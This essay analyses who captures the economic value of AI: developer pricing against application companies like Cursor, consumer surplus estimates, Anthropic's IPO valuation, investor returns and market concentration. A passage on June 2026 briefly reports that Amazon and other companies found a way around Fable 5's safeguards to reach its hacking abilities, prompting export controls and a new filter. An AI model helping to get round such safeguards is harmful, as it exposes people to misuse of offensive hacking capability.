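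A developer can sell its own application at a price that is hard for its customers to match. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, citing Forbes, reports an internal Cursor analysis which found that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscriber could use up to $2,000 worth of computing power in 2025. The article also includes a second person's estimate that the amount had since risen to about $5,000. If Cursor had to pay $5,000 for the same work, a $200 subscription would cover only 4 percent of its cost.

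Those figures assume the most a subscriber could use, and one comes from a competitor. The average subscriber probably uses far less. The figures may also overstate Anthropic's own costs if the analysts valued the computing power at the prices Anthropic charges other companies. Cursor would still be at a disadvantage in that case, because it pays those prices.

A developer can also cut off an application company's access to its models. Anthropic did this to the coding company Windsurf in 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it. An application company may therefore need a second supplier even if it expects to use the first for nearly everything.

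In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent meeting and told staff that the company had to build its own model. Cursor based its Composer models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi, but said that more than 85 percent of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own. Sacra attributes the improvement in Cursor's margin to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models.

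Cursor didn't have much power over its own customers either. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes businesses leaving after Cursor raised its prices. Some moved to Claude Code, and others moved to free, open-source software that connects a model to their code. The free tools cut some coding bills by as much as 97 percent.

Even so, Cursor's owners sold it for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX obtained an option to buy the company at that price in April 2026, having absorbed the AI developer xAI in February. xAI's Grok models had fallen behind, especially at coding (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The sale took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

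The price was about 22 times Cursor's annualised revenue in the spring, so Cursor's weak margins alone don't explain it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had said that recent versions of Grok improved a lot after training on Cursor's data. Cursor needed computing power and said it planned to use SpaceX's chips to build stronger models that cost less to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). In Teece's terms, Cursor owned complementary assets that a trailing developer lacked. These assets seem to have been worth more to SpaceX than Cursor could earn from them on its own.

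### What happens when application companies compete harder?

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how competition between application companies affects the AI developer that supplies them. In the model, one developer sells two rival application companies access to its AI model. The paper gives the real example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both adapted OpenAI's models for their legal assistants.

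The developer charges each company a fee for using the model and another for fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the company's own data. More data makes the product better, but preparing it takes work. Thomson Reuters spent a reported 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions. After choosing how much data to use, each company sets its price, and its sales are

sales = 1 − p + q − P(p − p′) + Q(q − q′)

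Here p and q are the company's price and quality, and p′ and q′ are its rival's. P measures how readily customers move to the cheaper product, and Q measures how readily they move to the better one.

Stronger price competition among application companies (a higher P) can raise or lower the developer's profit. When the companies cut their prices, more people use their products, so the developer collects more usage fees. But the companies also earn less from each sale, so they have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. The developer then loses fine-tuning fees, and worse products also reduce usage. These losses are larger when Q is high, because the developer was then charging more for fine-tuning. Above a certain level of Q, stronger price competition lowers the developer's profit.

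A higher Q always raises the developer's profit and lowers the application companies' profits. If Q is 0.5, a company that improves its quality by 1 while its rival does nothing gains 1.5 in sales, and the rival loses 0.5. If both improve by 1, each gains only 1. Neither can safely stop investing, so both buy more fine-tuning, and the developer charges more for it.

Application companies can gain from stronger price competition. The developer may cut its fees to encourage fine-tuning, which can save the companies more than they lose by charging their customers less. But when computing and data preparation are cheap, stronger price competition can reduce quality so much that customers end up worse off despite the lower prices. Stronger quality competition always benefits customers.

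These results come from a model with a single developer that has no competing application. Cursor's suppliers competed with each other, and one of them also became Cursor's competitor. Cursor could also train Composer from an open-weight model, so Anthropic couldn't charge a fee for that training. Qian and colleagues' explanation of quality competition still seems useful for coding tools, whose makers have to keep paying for better models because their rivals do.

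### How much is AI worth to the people who use it?

Company accounts don't show how much users benefit beyond what they pay, so economists have asked users directly. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. In an online experiment, people chose between keeping generative AI and giving it up for a month in return for money. The average user wanted about $98. The annual total is that amount multiplied by 12 months and roughly 82 million adult users.

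Collis and Brynjolfsson compared this with the main sellers' revenue from generative AI, about $7 billion. On those figures, users kept more than 90 percent of the combined total, even before subtracting the companies' costs. Stanford University's AI Index put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimates may be too high. The estimates also measure the loss of all generative AI. Someone who would want $98 to give up every chatbot might want only a few dollars to give up ChatGPT if Claude and Gemini were still available. That smaller amount is closer to what OpenAI could charge. The estimates leave out most of the gains to businesses and the losses of people whose work AI replaces.

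For businesses, economists can work from how much customers buy at different prices. If a 1 percent price rise always reduces use by e percent, and e is above 1, then

consumer surplus = spending / (e − 1)

Demirer and colleagues estimated that e for language models was slightly above 1. If e were 1.1, customers would gain $10 for every dollar they spend, compared with $2 at 1.5 and $1 at 2, so a small difference in e changes the answer greatly. For total use, e is probably lower than their estimate, and if it is 1 or lower, the formula gives no finite answer. The formula also assumes that customers would respond to enormous price rises as they do to small ones, but nobody has observed their response to enormous rises.

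### Do businesses keep their savings?

A business that gains from AI may have to pass the gain on to its own customers. Suppose accounting firms charge $100 for a tax return that costs them $90 to prepare, and AI lowers that cost to $60, including the price of the AI. The first firm to use AI can keep charging $100 and earn $40 per return. Once every firm uses it, competition may push the price down to $70, and each firm would again earn $10 per return.

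| Who uses AI | Price of a return | Firm's profit | Client saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| One firm | $100 | $40 | $0 |
| Every firm | $70 | $10 | $30 |
| Every firm, but one saves $45 | $70 | $25 for that firm | $30 |

In the last row, one firm has private data that helps it save $45 instead of $30. It keeps the extra $15 because its rivals can't match the saving. The difficulty of reorganising work is therefore not enough to support Garicano and Saa-Requejo's third thesis. A company keeps its gains for long only if its competitors can't reorganise in the same way. If they all eventually succeed, their customers benefit most.

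The developer's fees also affect how much reaches those customers. Athey and Scott Morton model a developer with market power that charges businesses both for each use of AI and for access to it. In their model, a business sets its price at a fixed multiple of the cost of serving one more customer. If that multiple is 1.25, an extra dollar in usage fees per customer raises the price by $1.25.

An access fee makes it harder for a business to survive, even though it doesn't change the cost of an extra sale. With the same multiple, a business keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales to cover its fixed costs, so it needs another $5 of sales to cover each extra dollar in access fees. The market then supports fewer businesses, and customers have less choice. If a regulator limits only one of the two fees, the developer can recover the lost income by raising the other.

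## What do investors stand to gain?

Users benefit from AI as soon as they use it, but an investor gains only if the company later earns enough to justify the price of its shares. A developer can therefore capture a lot of value and still be a bad investment. Suppose its models are worth $500 billion a year to customers, and it captures 20 percent of that, or $100 billion, after the cost of serving them. If it then spends $60 billion on research and on training its next model, its profit is $40 billion. Someone who bought the whole company for $400 billion earns 10 percent a year, but someone who paid $1.75 trillion earns only 2.3 percent.

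### What does Anthropic's share price assume?

In November 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it announced that the banks running the sale had used an option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It was the largest stock-market debut on record. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares rose 17 percent on their first day, 19 November, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Within a week they had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December they were 45 percent above the offer price, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That implies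 a value of about $2.2 trillion.

These totals depend on which shares one counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the company, so there are about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion figure seems to include shares that lenders and staff have the right to receive later. The larger figure is more useful to a buyer, because those shares will also have a claim on the profits.

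Investors often compare a company's price with its yearly profit. To trade at 25 times earnings, a company worth $1.75 trillion would need to earn $70 billion a year. That is slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue, which is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

Annual earnings of $70 billion wouldn't be enough to reward someone who bought at a $1.75 trillion valuation, because the price already reflects that level of earnings. The table shows the buyer's return if the shares still cost 25 times earnings in ten years and the company paid no dividends and issued no new shares.

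| Yearly profit in ten years | Value of the company | Buyer's return per year |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | $0.9 trillion | −7% |
| $70 billion | $1.75 trillion | 0% |
| $140 billion | $3.5 trillion | 7% |
| $182 billion | $4.5 trillion | 10% |

Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for valuing companies, thinks profits on that scale are plausible. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), he set out to value Anthropic based on its most likely path. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he arrived at $1.48 trillion, assuming that revenue approaches $1 trillion by 2036 and that 27 to 28 percent of it is operating profit. The offer price was close to his estimate, but the price in early December was almost 50 percent above it.

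His own range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. The research firm New Constructs is far more pessimistic and thinks Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion, and that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Phalippou doubts that anyone can make such forecasts, since nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years (Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*). Even the developers can't reliably predict one year ahead. Axios reported in the spring that Anthropic had reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI had missed its targets.

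### OpenAI and the autumn fall in AI shares

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It was valued at $852 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026). In its current funding round it is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a higher target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It has also cut the amount it wants to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion, and Huxiu reports that it had found only about $11 billion by 6 November.

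At 25 times earnings, a $1.25 trillion valuation requires a yearly profit of $50 billion. That equals OpenAI's annualised revenue, which barely grew in October and November. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, but advertising, one of OpenAI's main hopes, brings in only about 6 percent of revenue. Still, a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at the $40 billion it expects to use up in 2027.

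Doubts about OpenAI's revenue contributed to a wider fall in AI shares. In early October, the Financial Times reported that the company's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than the $70 billion reported earlier, and shares in chipmakers and smaller cloud companies dropped (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

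Interest rates also played a part. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, reports that shares in the indebted cloud company CoreWeave fell 15.5 percent on 14 October after bad inflation figures made another rate rise more likely. Higher rates also reduce the value of companies without debt if most of their profits lie far in the future. To an investor who wants 10 percent a year, $100 in ten years is worth $38.60 today. At 11 percent, it is worth $35.20, about 9 percent less.

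The autumn market drop is therefore weak evidence about whether AI developers will ever earn enough. Two weeks after the worst day of the drop, Anthropic sold its shares above its advertised price range, although its bankers had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation.

### When can a developer stop spending?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's main worry for investors is that developers can never safely stop spending on research and take their profits. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year before research costs and spends $30 billion of that on research to stay ahead. If it stopped that spending, its yearly profit would rise from $10 billion to $40 billion. But with a four-month lead, it would collect only about $10 billion extra before a rival caught up and forced its prices down.

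Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, one would cost about $14 billion in three years, so revenue has to grow very fast just to keep profits level.

Anthropic has also promised much of its future income to suppliers. Nolan reports that its filing discloses about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Besides the ten-year deal with Amazon, the commitments include at least $121 billion to Google by July 2033. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these amounts "regardless of actual usage". The commitments secure computing power that Anthropic's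 rivals also want, but would become a heavy burden if its growth stopped.

Shareholders can't force Anthropic to pay out its profits either. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board (Anthropic). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the people its work affects. Mowshowitz titled one section of his writing on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends". Shareholders can still sell their shares, but the buyer also needs a reason to expect profits eventually.

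### Was EMI really ruined by reinvestment?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo use EMI, the inventor of the CT scanner, as their example of this trap. They are right that the company needed rescuing, since Thorn Electrical Industries took it over at the end of 1979.

But Teece told the story differently in his 1986 article. EMI began selling the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece's main explanation was that hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI wasn't set up to provide. Rivals such as General Electric could copy the machine and already had the sales and service staff. American rules meant to control health costs also reduced demand, and EMI's record business was struggling at the same time.

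EMI's history shows the risk of relying on other companies to reach customers, as well as the role of reinvestment. Lichtenberg reports that sales through other companies' cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run those marketplaces, keep a fee and sell competing models. But Anthropic also has a large direct business, which puts it in a better position than EMI.

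### When does reinvestment pay?

Reinvestment can make shareholders rich if it leads to a position that rivals can't attack. Amazon has never paid a dividend, but its early shareholders did extremely well because the business it built with their money became very valuable.

For an AI developer, this could happen if its lead grows, for example through self-improvement, or if its rivals run out of money. Suppose the developer has to spend an extra $30 billion a year for five years, after which one company wins and earns an extra $40 billion a year indefinitely. If investors want a 10 percent annual return, the spending costs $114 billion in today's money and the prize is worth $248 billion. The bet pays if the developer has a better than 46 percent chance of winning. Three equally strong developers would each have a 33 percent chance, so each would expect to lose money. A larger prize, or one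 that two companies could share, would change the answer.

The rivals are unlikely to run out of money soon. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its offering, and it has since raised almost $118 billion more, before fees. OpenAI has $130 billion, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits. OpenAI's trouble raising money could matter later, but for the next few years, investors who expect reinvestment to pay are mainly betting that leads will grow or that the market will be very large.

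Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz reads its filing as telling new shareholders that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Companies rarely disclose such dependence on one technical achievement.

### Which future are investors paying for?

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes several ways the market for AI models could develop. Gertz and Kilcrease give no probabilities but think a market with a few strong competitors is perhaps the most likely outcome. The last column of the table adds what each outcome would probably mean for a developer's shareholders.

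| Scenario | How it could happen | Developer's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| One company dominates | A small lead grows through self-improvement | Huge gains for the winner's owners, heavy losses for the others |
| A few strong rivals | High costs keep newcomers out, but nobody gets far ahead | Good profits if the rivals don't compete them away |
| "Good enough" AI | Most customers choose models with about 80 percent of the performance for about 10 percent of the price | A small, expensive market at the top, unless the leaders also win the cheap one |
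| Models become a commodity | Followers copy quickly, or new methods make training cheap | Low profits, and little reason to pay for the next model |

Present valuations can't be justified if models become a commodity. Even with $1 trillion in revenue, Anthropic would earn only $50 billion at a 5 percent profit margin, less than the $70 billion it needs to support a $1.75 trillion valuation at 25 times earnings. If customers settle for "good enough" AI, these valuations would make sense only if the leading developers also sold most of the cheaper models.

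Damodaran's estimate looks most like a market with a few strong rivals. A margin of 27 to 28 percent is high, but about half of Nvidia's current net profit margin. This scenario could support the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI if the market grows as much as he expects.

But the price can also reflect a small chance of an enormous success. Suppose Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of dominating the market and being worth $10 trillion, a 50 percent chance of sharing the market and being worth $2 trillion, and a 40 percent chance of being worth only $200 billion. The weighted average is about $2.1 trillion, close to its early December price. Almost half of that comes from the 10 percent chance of dominance, and a buyer has a 40 percent chance of losing about 90 percent of their money. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a high share price doesn't mean most investors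 expect one developer to win.

### One developer, several, or their suppliers?

An investor who expects one winner but doesn't know which can buy shares in several developers. Suppose two developers each cost $1 trillion, and one will become worth $3 trillion while the other becomes worthless. Someone who invests in only one has an even chance of tripling their money or losing it all. Someone who splits the money equally gains 50 percent either way, which is the same average return with much less risk. Splitting doesn't help if models become a commodity, though, because both developers would then lose value.

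Some investors already own shares in competing developers. One who had shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant developer would be the bigger worry, because government and business customers need to be able to shop around.

Investors who buy Nvidia or TSMC don't have to choose a developer, and Nvidia is already profitable. But its shareholders depend on developers continuing to spend. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and CoreWeave's fell 12 percent, while Anthropic's hardly moved. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so the report wasn't the only cause. Still, suppliers' shares can fall on bad news about one developer even when its closest rival's shares don't.

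Suppliers increasingly own shares in developers too. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the company's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no customer has paid for AI.

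In March, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued that money circulating in this way had inflated developers' valuations and that the arrangement was collapsing. Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since then. Its public offering also answers part of the objection, because outside buyers supplied more than three-quarters of the $119.5 billion that the two sales raised. However, their willingness to pay that price doesn't show that future profits will justify it.

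### Who owns the developers?

Lichtenberg's figures and Anthropic's announcements give a rough picture of who owned the company after its offering:

| Owner | Share of the company | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 15% | $161 billion |
| Google | about 13% | $147 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | about 8% | $94 billion |
| Other suppliers (shares bought in November) | about 1% | $16 billion |
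| Founders, staff, funds and other earlier investors | about 62% | about $690 billion |

Amazon can also convert loans into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Neither Amazon nor Google gets votes from these shares, but at the offer price their combined gain was about $260 billion on an investment of roughly $51 billion.

Most of the increase in Anthropic's valuation so far came before the public could buy shares. The valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. In 2024, the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold a stake that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8 percent. The stake was worth about $1.5 billion at Anthropic's February 2024 valuation. Even if later share issues had halved that percentage, the stake would have been worth about $44 billion at the offer price.

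Many more people own part of Anthropic indirectly, through pension funds and other funds that hold Amazon and Google. These gains are still spread unevenly, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all household-owned shares, according to Federal Reserve data. People without shares benefit mainly if competition keeps AI prices low, which would disappoint the developers' investors.

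Gifts could spread the gains further. Anthropic plans to put an initial 5 percent of its equity into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Patience. That stake would be worth around $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

A charity has a much larger stake in OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it said the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it, held about 26 percent. Microsoft had about 27 percent, and staff and other investors had the rest. New investors have since reduced these percentages, but even 20 percent would be worth $250 billion at OpenAI's target valuation. If OpenAI became extremely profitable, a large part of the gains would go to the Foundation, whose board would decide who benefits.

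## Could a developer far ahead of the rest keep most of the value?

An investor who hopes for a single winner has to assume that the winner could turn its lead into income. Suppose one developer gets 48 points ahead of everyone else on the ECI, about the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of late November 2026. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, its rivals would need more than three years to gain those 48 points. The leader might have built its lead within months through self-improvement, and its rivals might gain the points sooner if their own progress speeds up.

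### Charging high prices

A leader with no close rival can charge up to what customers would otherwise pay for an alternative, or lose by going without. Often the alternative is an older model, and if that already sorts a company's email well, the company has no reason to pay extra for a better one. If the only alternative is a lawyer who charges $1,000, the leader can charge nearly $1,000, however little computing power the job takes. The leader could charge the most for work that neither people nor other models can do, where the price is limited only by what the result is worth to the customer.

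Human workers limit what an AI developer can charge, but that limit can fall. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, an AI supplier without competitors typically charges the most it can before businesses go back to employing people. If AI has pushed many of those people into worse-paid jobs, businesses could hire them back for less, so the supplier has to charge less too. For example, a developer that replaced most lawyers couldn't keep charging what lawyers used to earn.

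Even a monopolist leaves its customers some of the value if it charges them all the same price. Suppose three customers value a task at $100, $60 and $20, and the cost of running the model is negligible. The most profitable single price is $60, which earns $120 and leaves the first customer $40 better off. The third customer buys nothing. With a separate price for each customer, the developer could collect nearly all of the $180.

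To do that, it has to know what the task is worth to each customer and stop the $20 customer from reselling to the others. AI developers can do both better than most sellers, because they run the model themselves and can often see what kind of work customers use it for.

The leader also earns little from high prices until customers are ready to use its model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that AI agents handled less than a tenth of the activity in nearly every business function. Many organisations would need years to make full use of a much better model, and the leader's rivals could catch up in that time.

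### Using the best model itself

The leader could also keep its model to itself and make money by using it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel imagined that the trading firm Jane Street earns $200 million a year from a megawatt of AI and is willing to pay Anthropic $100 million for it. If Anthropic could earn more than $100 million by using that megawatt itself, it would have no reason to sell.

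A good trading model is worth more when competitors don't have it, which gives its developer a reason to keep it private. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models traded with one another in groups of three. A model's profit rose with its own ability but fell as the group's average ability rose. A developer that sold its model to every trading firm would therefore remove much of the advantage those firms were paying for.

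But trading profits are small compared with what AI might be worth. Jane Street made about $20 billion from trading in 2024, less than a third of Anthropic's annualized revenue for its latest quarter. A leading developer that traded much more than that would move prices against itself, and other traders would become wary of a firm that always seemed to know more than they did.

Using the model for research can extend the lead, but it earns nothing until the developer sells something. Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a developer with 20 gigawatts of computing power that moves another 10 percent of it, or 2 gigawatts, from customers to research. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to move computing power to research anyway, because they think more advanced AI will be far more profitable.

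Inventions may be a better way to profit from a secret model. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a developer that used a short lead to invent many medicines or materials could keep earning from them long after its rivals caught up. Physical testing would delay that income. If AI cut drug design from four years to a week, but trials and approval still took eight years, the whole process would shrink only from 12 years to about eight. American patent law also requires a human inventor, so the developer's staff would have to contribute significantly to each invention.

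Secrecy also protects the model from distillation, though not from theft. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on distillation and chips to slow China's development of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

### Competing with its customers

A developer so far ahead that it has no rivals can take much of an industry's gain from AI through its fees, without opening its own law firm, bank or drug company. Suppose AI saves an accounting firm $30 on each tax return. The developer can charge nearly $30 for the AI and let the firm deal with the clients. Opening its own firm would add only the ordinary profit from preparing tax returns, and the developer would have to hire accountants and take responsibility for their mistakes.

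A developer has more reason to enter its customers' markets if they use its model badly, or if AI can do the whole job without them. Software is the easiest market to enter, as Claude Code's success against Cursor suggests. Others are harder because a bank needs a licence, a hospital needs doctors, and many clients want to deal with a person they trust. Customers might also refuse to share their data with a developer that could become a competitor, although they would have less choice if no other model could do the work.

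Developers can also sell companies early or exclusive access to a model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI offering early access to GPT-4 to Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, which gave those companies an advantage over their competitors. Dylan Patel said Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for a very fast version of GPT-5.6. A developer years ahead of its rivals could auction exclusive access in one industry after another, and bidders would pay both to get the model and to keep it from their competitors.

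### Buying up the computing power

The leader could use its income to outbid everyone else for computing power. Dylan Patel thought that a developer earning $100 million from each megawatt of computing power could pay $50 million for it, and that most other owners would then have no good reason to keep theirs.

A developer with a large lead can also win a megawatt for less, since the next-best user might earn only $15 million from it. But TSMC and ASML also have few or no equals, so they could hold out for more. Any price between $15 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. If they split the difference, the suppliers get $57.5 million and the leader keeps $42.5 million.

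Open-weight models stop the price of renting computers from falling very low. Patel said that anyone could rent computers at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, download Moonshot's Kimi and sell its output at a profit.

Even a very rich developer can't quickly increase the supply of chips. It also needs land, electricity and permission to build data centres. Patel mentioned bans or moratoriums on data centres in New York and Texas, and he expected public opposition to AI to grow.

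### Does it matter where the growth comes from?

Forethought argues that power would be most concentrated if AI progress came from better software alone. A developer can improve software with the chips it already has, without much help from anyone else. If it also needs new chips and factories, the companies and countries that supply them can demand something in return.

| What AI improves | Who controls the growth | Countries most likely to be involved | How concentrated power is |
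|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | United States | Possibly in one company |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with some influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Less concentrated |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same owners and suppliers, plus mining, construction and energy companies | Many more, including China and the Gulf states | Widely spread |

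How much this helps the leader depends on how far software can improve before further progress requires more chips. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient, which equals four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leader could then get most of the way to extremely powerful AI before it had to bargain with anyone. But Forethought also considers it plausible that software progress slows after a thousandfold gain, or roughly one such jump. The leader would then have to wait for new chips while its rivals caught up.

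Forethought's argument is stronger on who could speed up AI than on who would profit from it. A company that improved its software alone would still need customers, patents or successful trading to earn anything from the improvement.

The argument also assumes that suppliers remain independent. A very rich leading developer could buy shares in them or sign contracts for most of their output. Power spread across many countries may still be concentrated within each one. Forethought thinks growth based on factories might favour authoritarian governments, because they can force through construction more easily.

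### Will the market end up with one developer or several?

Korinek and Vipra argue that the market could concentrate even without self-improvement, because the fixed cost of training a leading model is rising fast. If all developers together earn $100 billion a year before training costs, and each has to spend $30 billion a year on training, the market can support three of them. If training costs then double while those earnings grow by half, it can support only two. Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

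They compare AI with earlier digital platforms. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to make monopoly profits. Language models lack the strong network effects of those platforms, but users tend to stay with a product they know, developers learn something from their users' data, and the best internal model helps its owner build the next one.

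Their paper also contains evidence for the other side. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced a better model than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Its models later fell behind, so xAI is better evidence that a rich newcomer can enter the market than that it can stay at the top.

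Economists who expect several winners emphasise that customers can switch and that learning from data has limits. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help the follower more than the leader if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before. Rising costs are also a better reason to expect a few developers than a single one, unless the market stops growing.

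These replies are convincing while rivals are close. If one developer were three years ahead, customers who needed its new abilities couldn't get them from anyone else. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's point about open-weight models would still apply to work that older models can do. That might be most of the work businesses buy today, but a small part of what they would want from a much more capable model.

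### What happened to Anthropic in June 2026?

A developer also needs its government to let it sell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

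The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which is a shareholder, supplier and competitor of Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disputes this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

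The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for testing them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

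OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government had in effect begun to license models, even though the president's order of 2 June said it required no licences. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion. In October, the government had still not published its rules, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the government could tell which models they covered.

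The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a leading developer's sales within hours, without winning a court case. It can also ask for something in return for letting them resume. A leader that charged very high prices might therefore have to share its income with the state or accept price limits. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Political connections could then matter more than having the best model.

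But the order is weaker evidence about a developer that uses its model only in-house, because it didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models, and such a developer has no model sales to lose. Dylan Patel expects governments to restrict internal use as well, though outsiders would find that much harder to check.

Anthropic also lost only two of its models, for less than three weeks, and its revenue still grew 47 percent the following quarter. A government might hesitate to shut down a model that its own army or hospitals relied on, or worry that doing so would help foreign rivals. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the new restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese developers. A developer years ahead of everyone else would be more dangerous to leave alone, but a government would also lose more by stopping it.

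### What could competition law do?

Competition law might not prevent high prices. In the United States, a company that wins a monopoly by making a better product may charge whatever customers will pay. It breaks the law if it gains or protects the monopoly unfairly, for example by making suppliers refuse to serve its rivals. European law can forbid excessive prices, but the authorities would have to work out a fair price for a model unlike any other. A large market share doesn't prove market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient companies also win larger shares.

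Korinek and Vipra suggest stronger powers to block acquisitions and rules, like those for electricity companies, that would stop a developer from favouring some customers. They also suggest making leading developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. That would reduce the lead itself, but it could give more people access to a model that is good at hacking.

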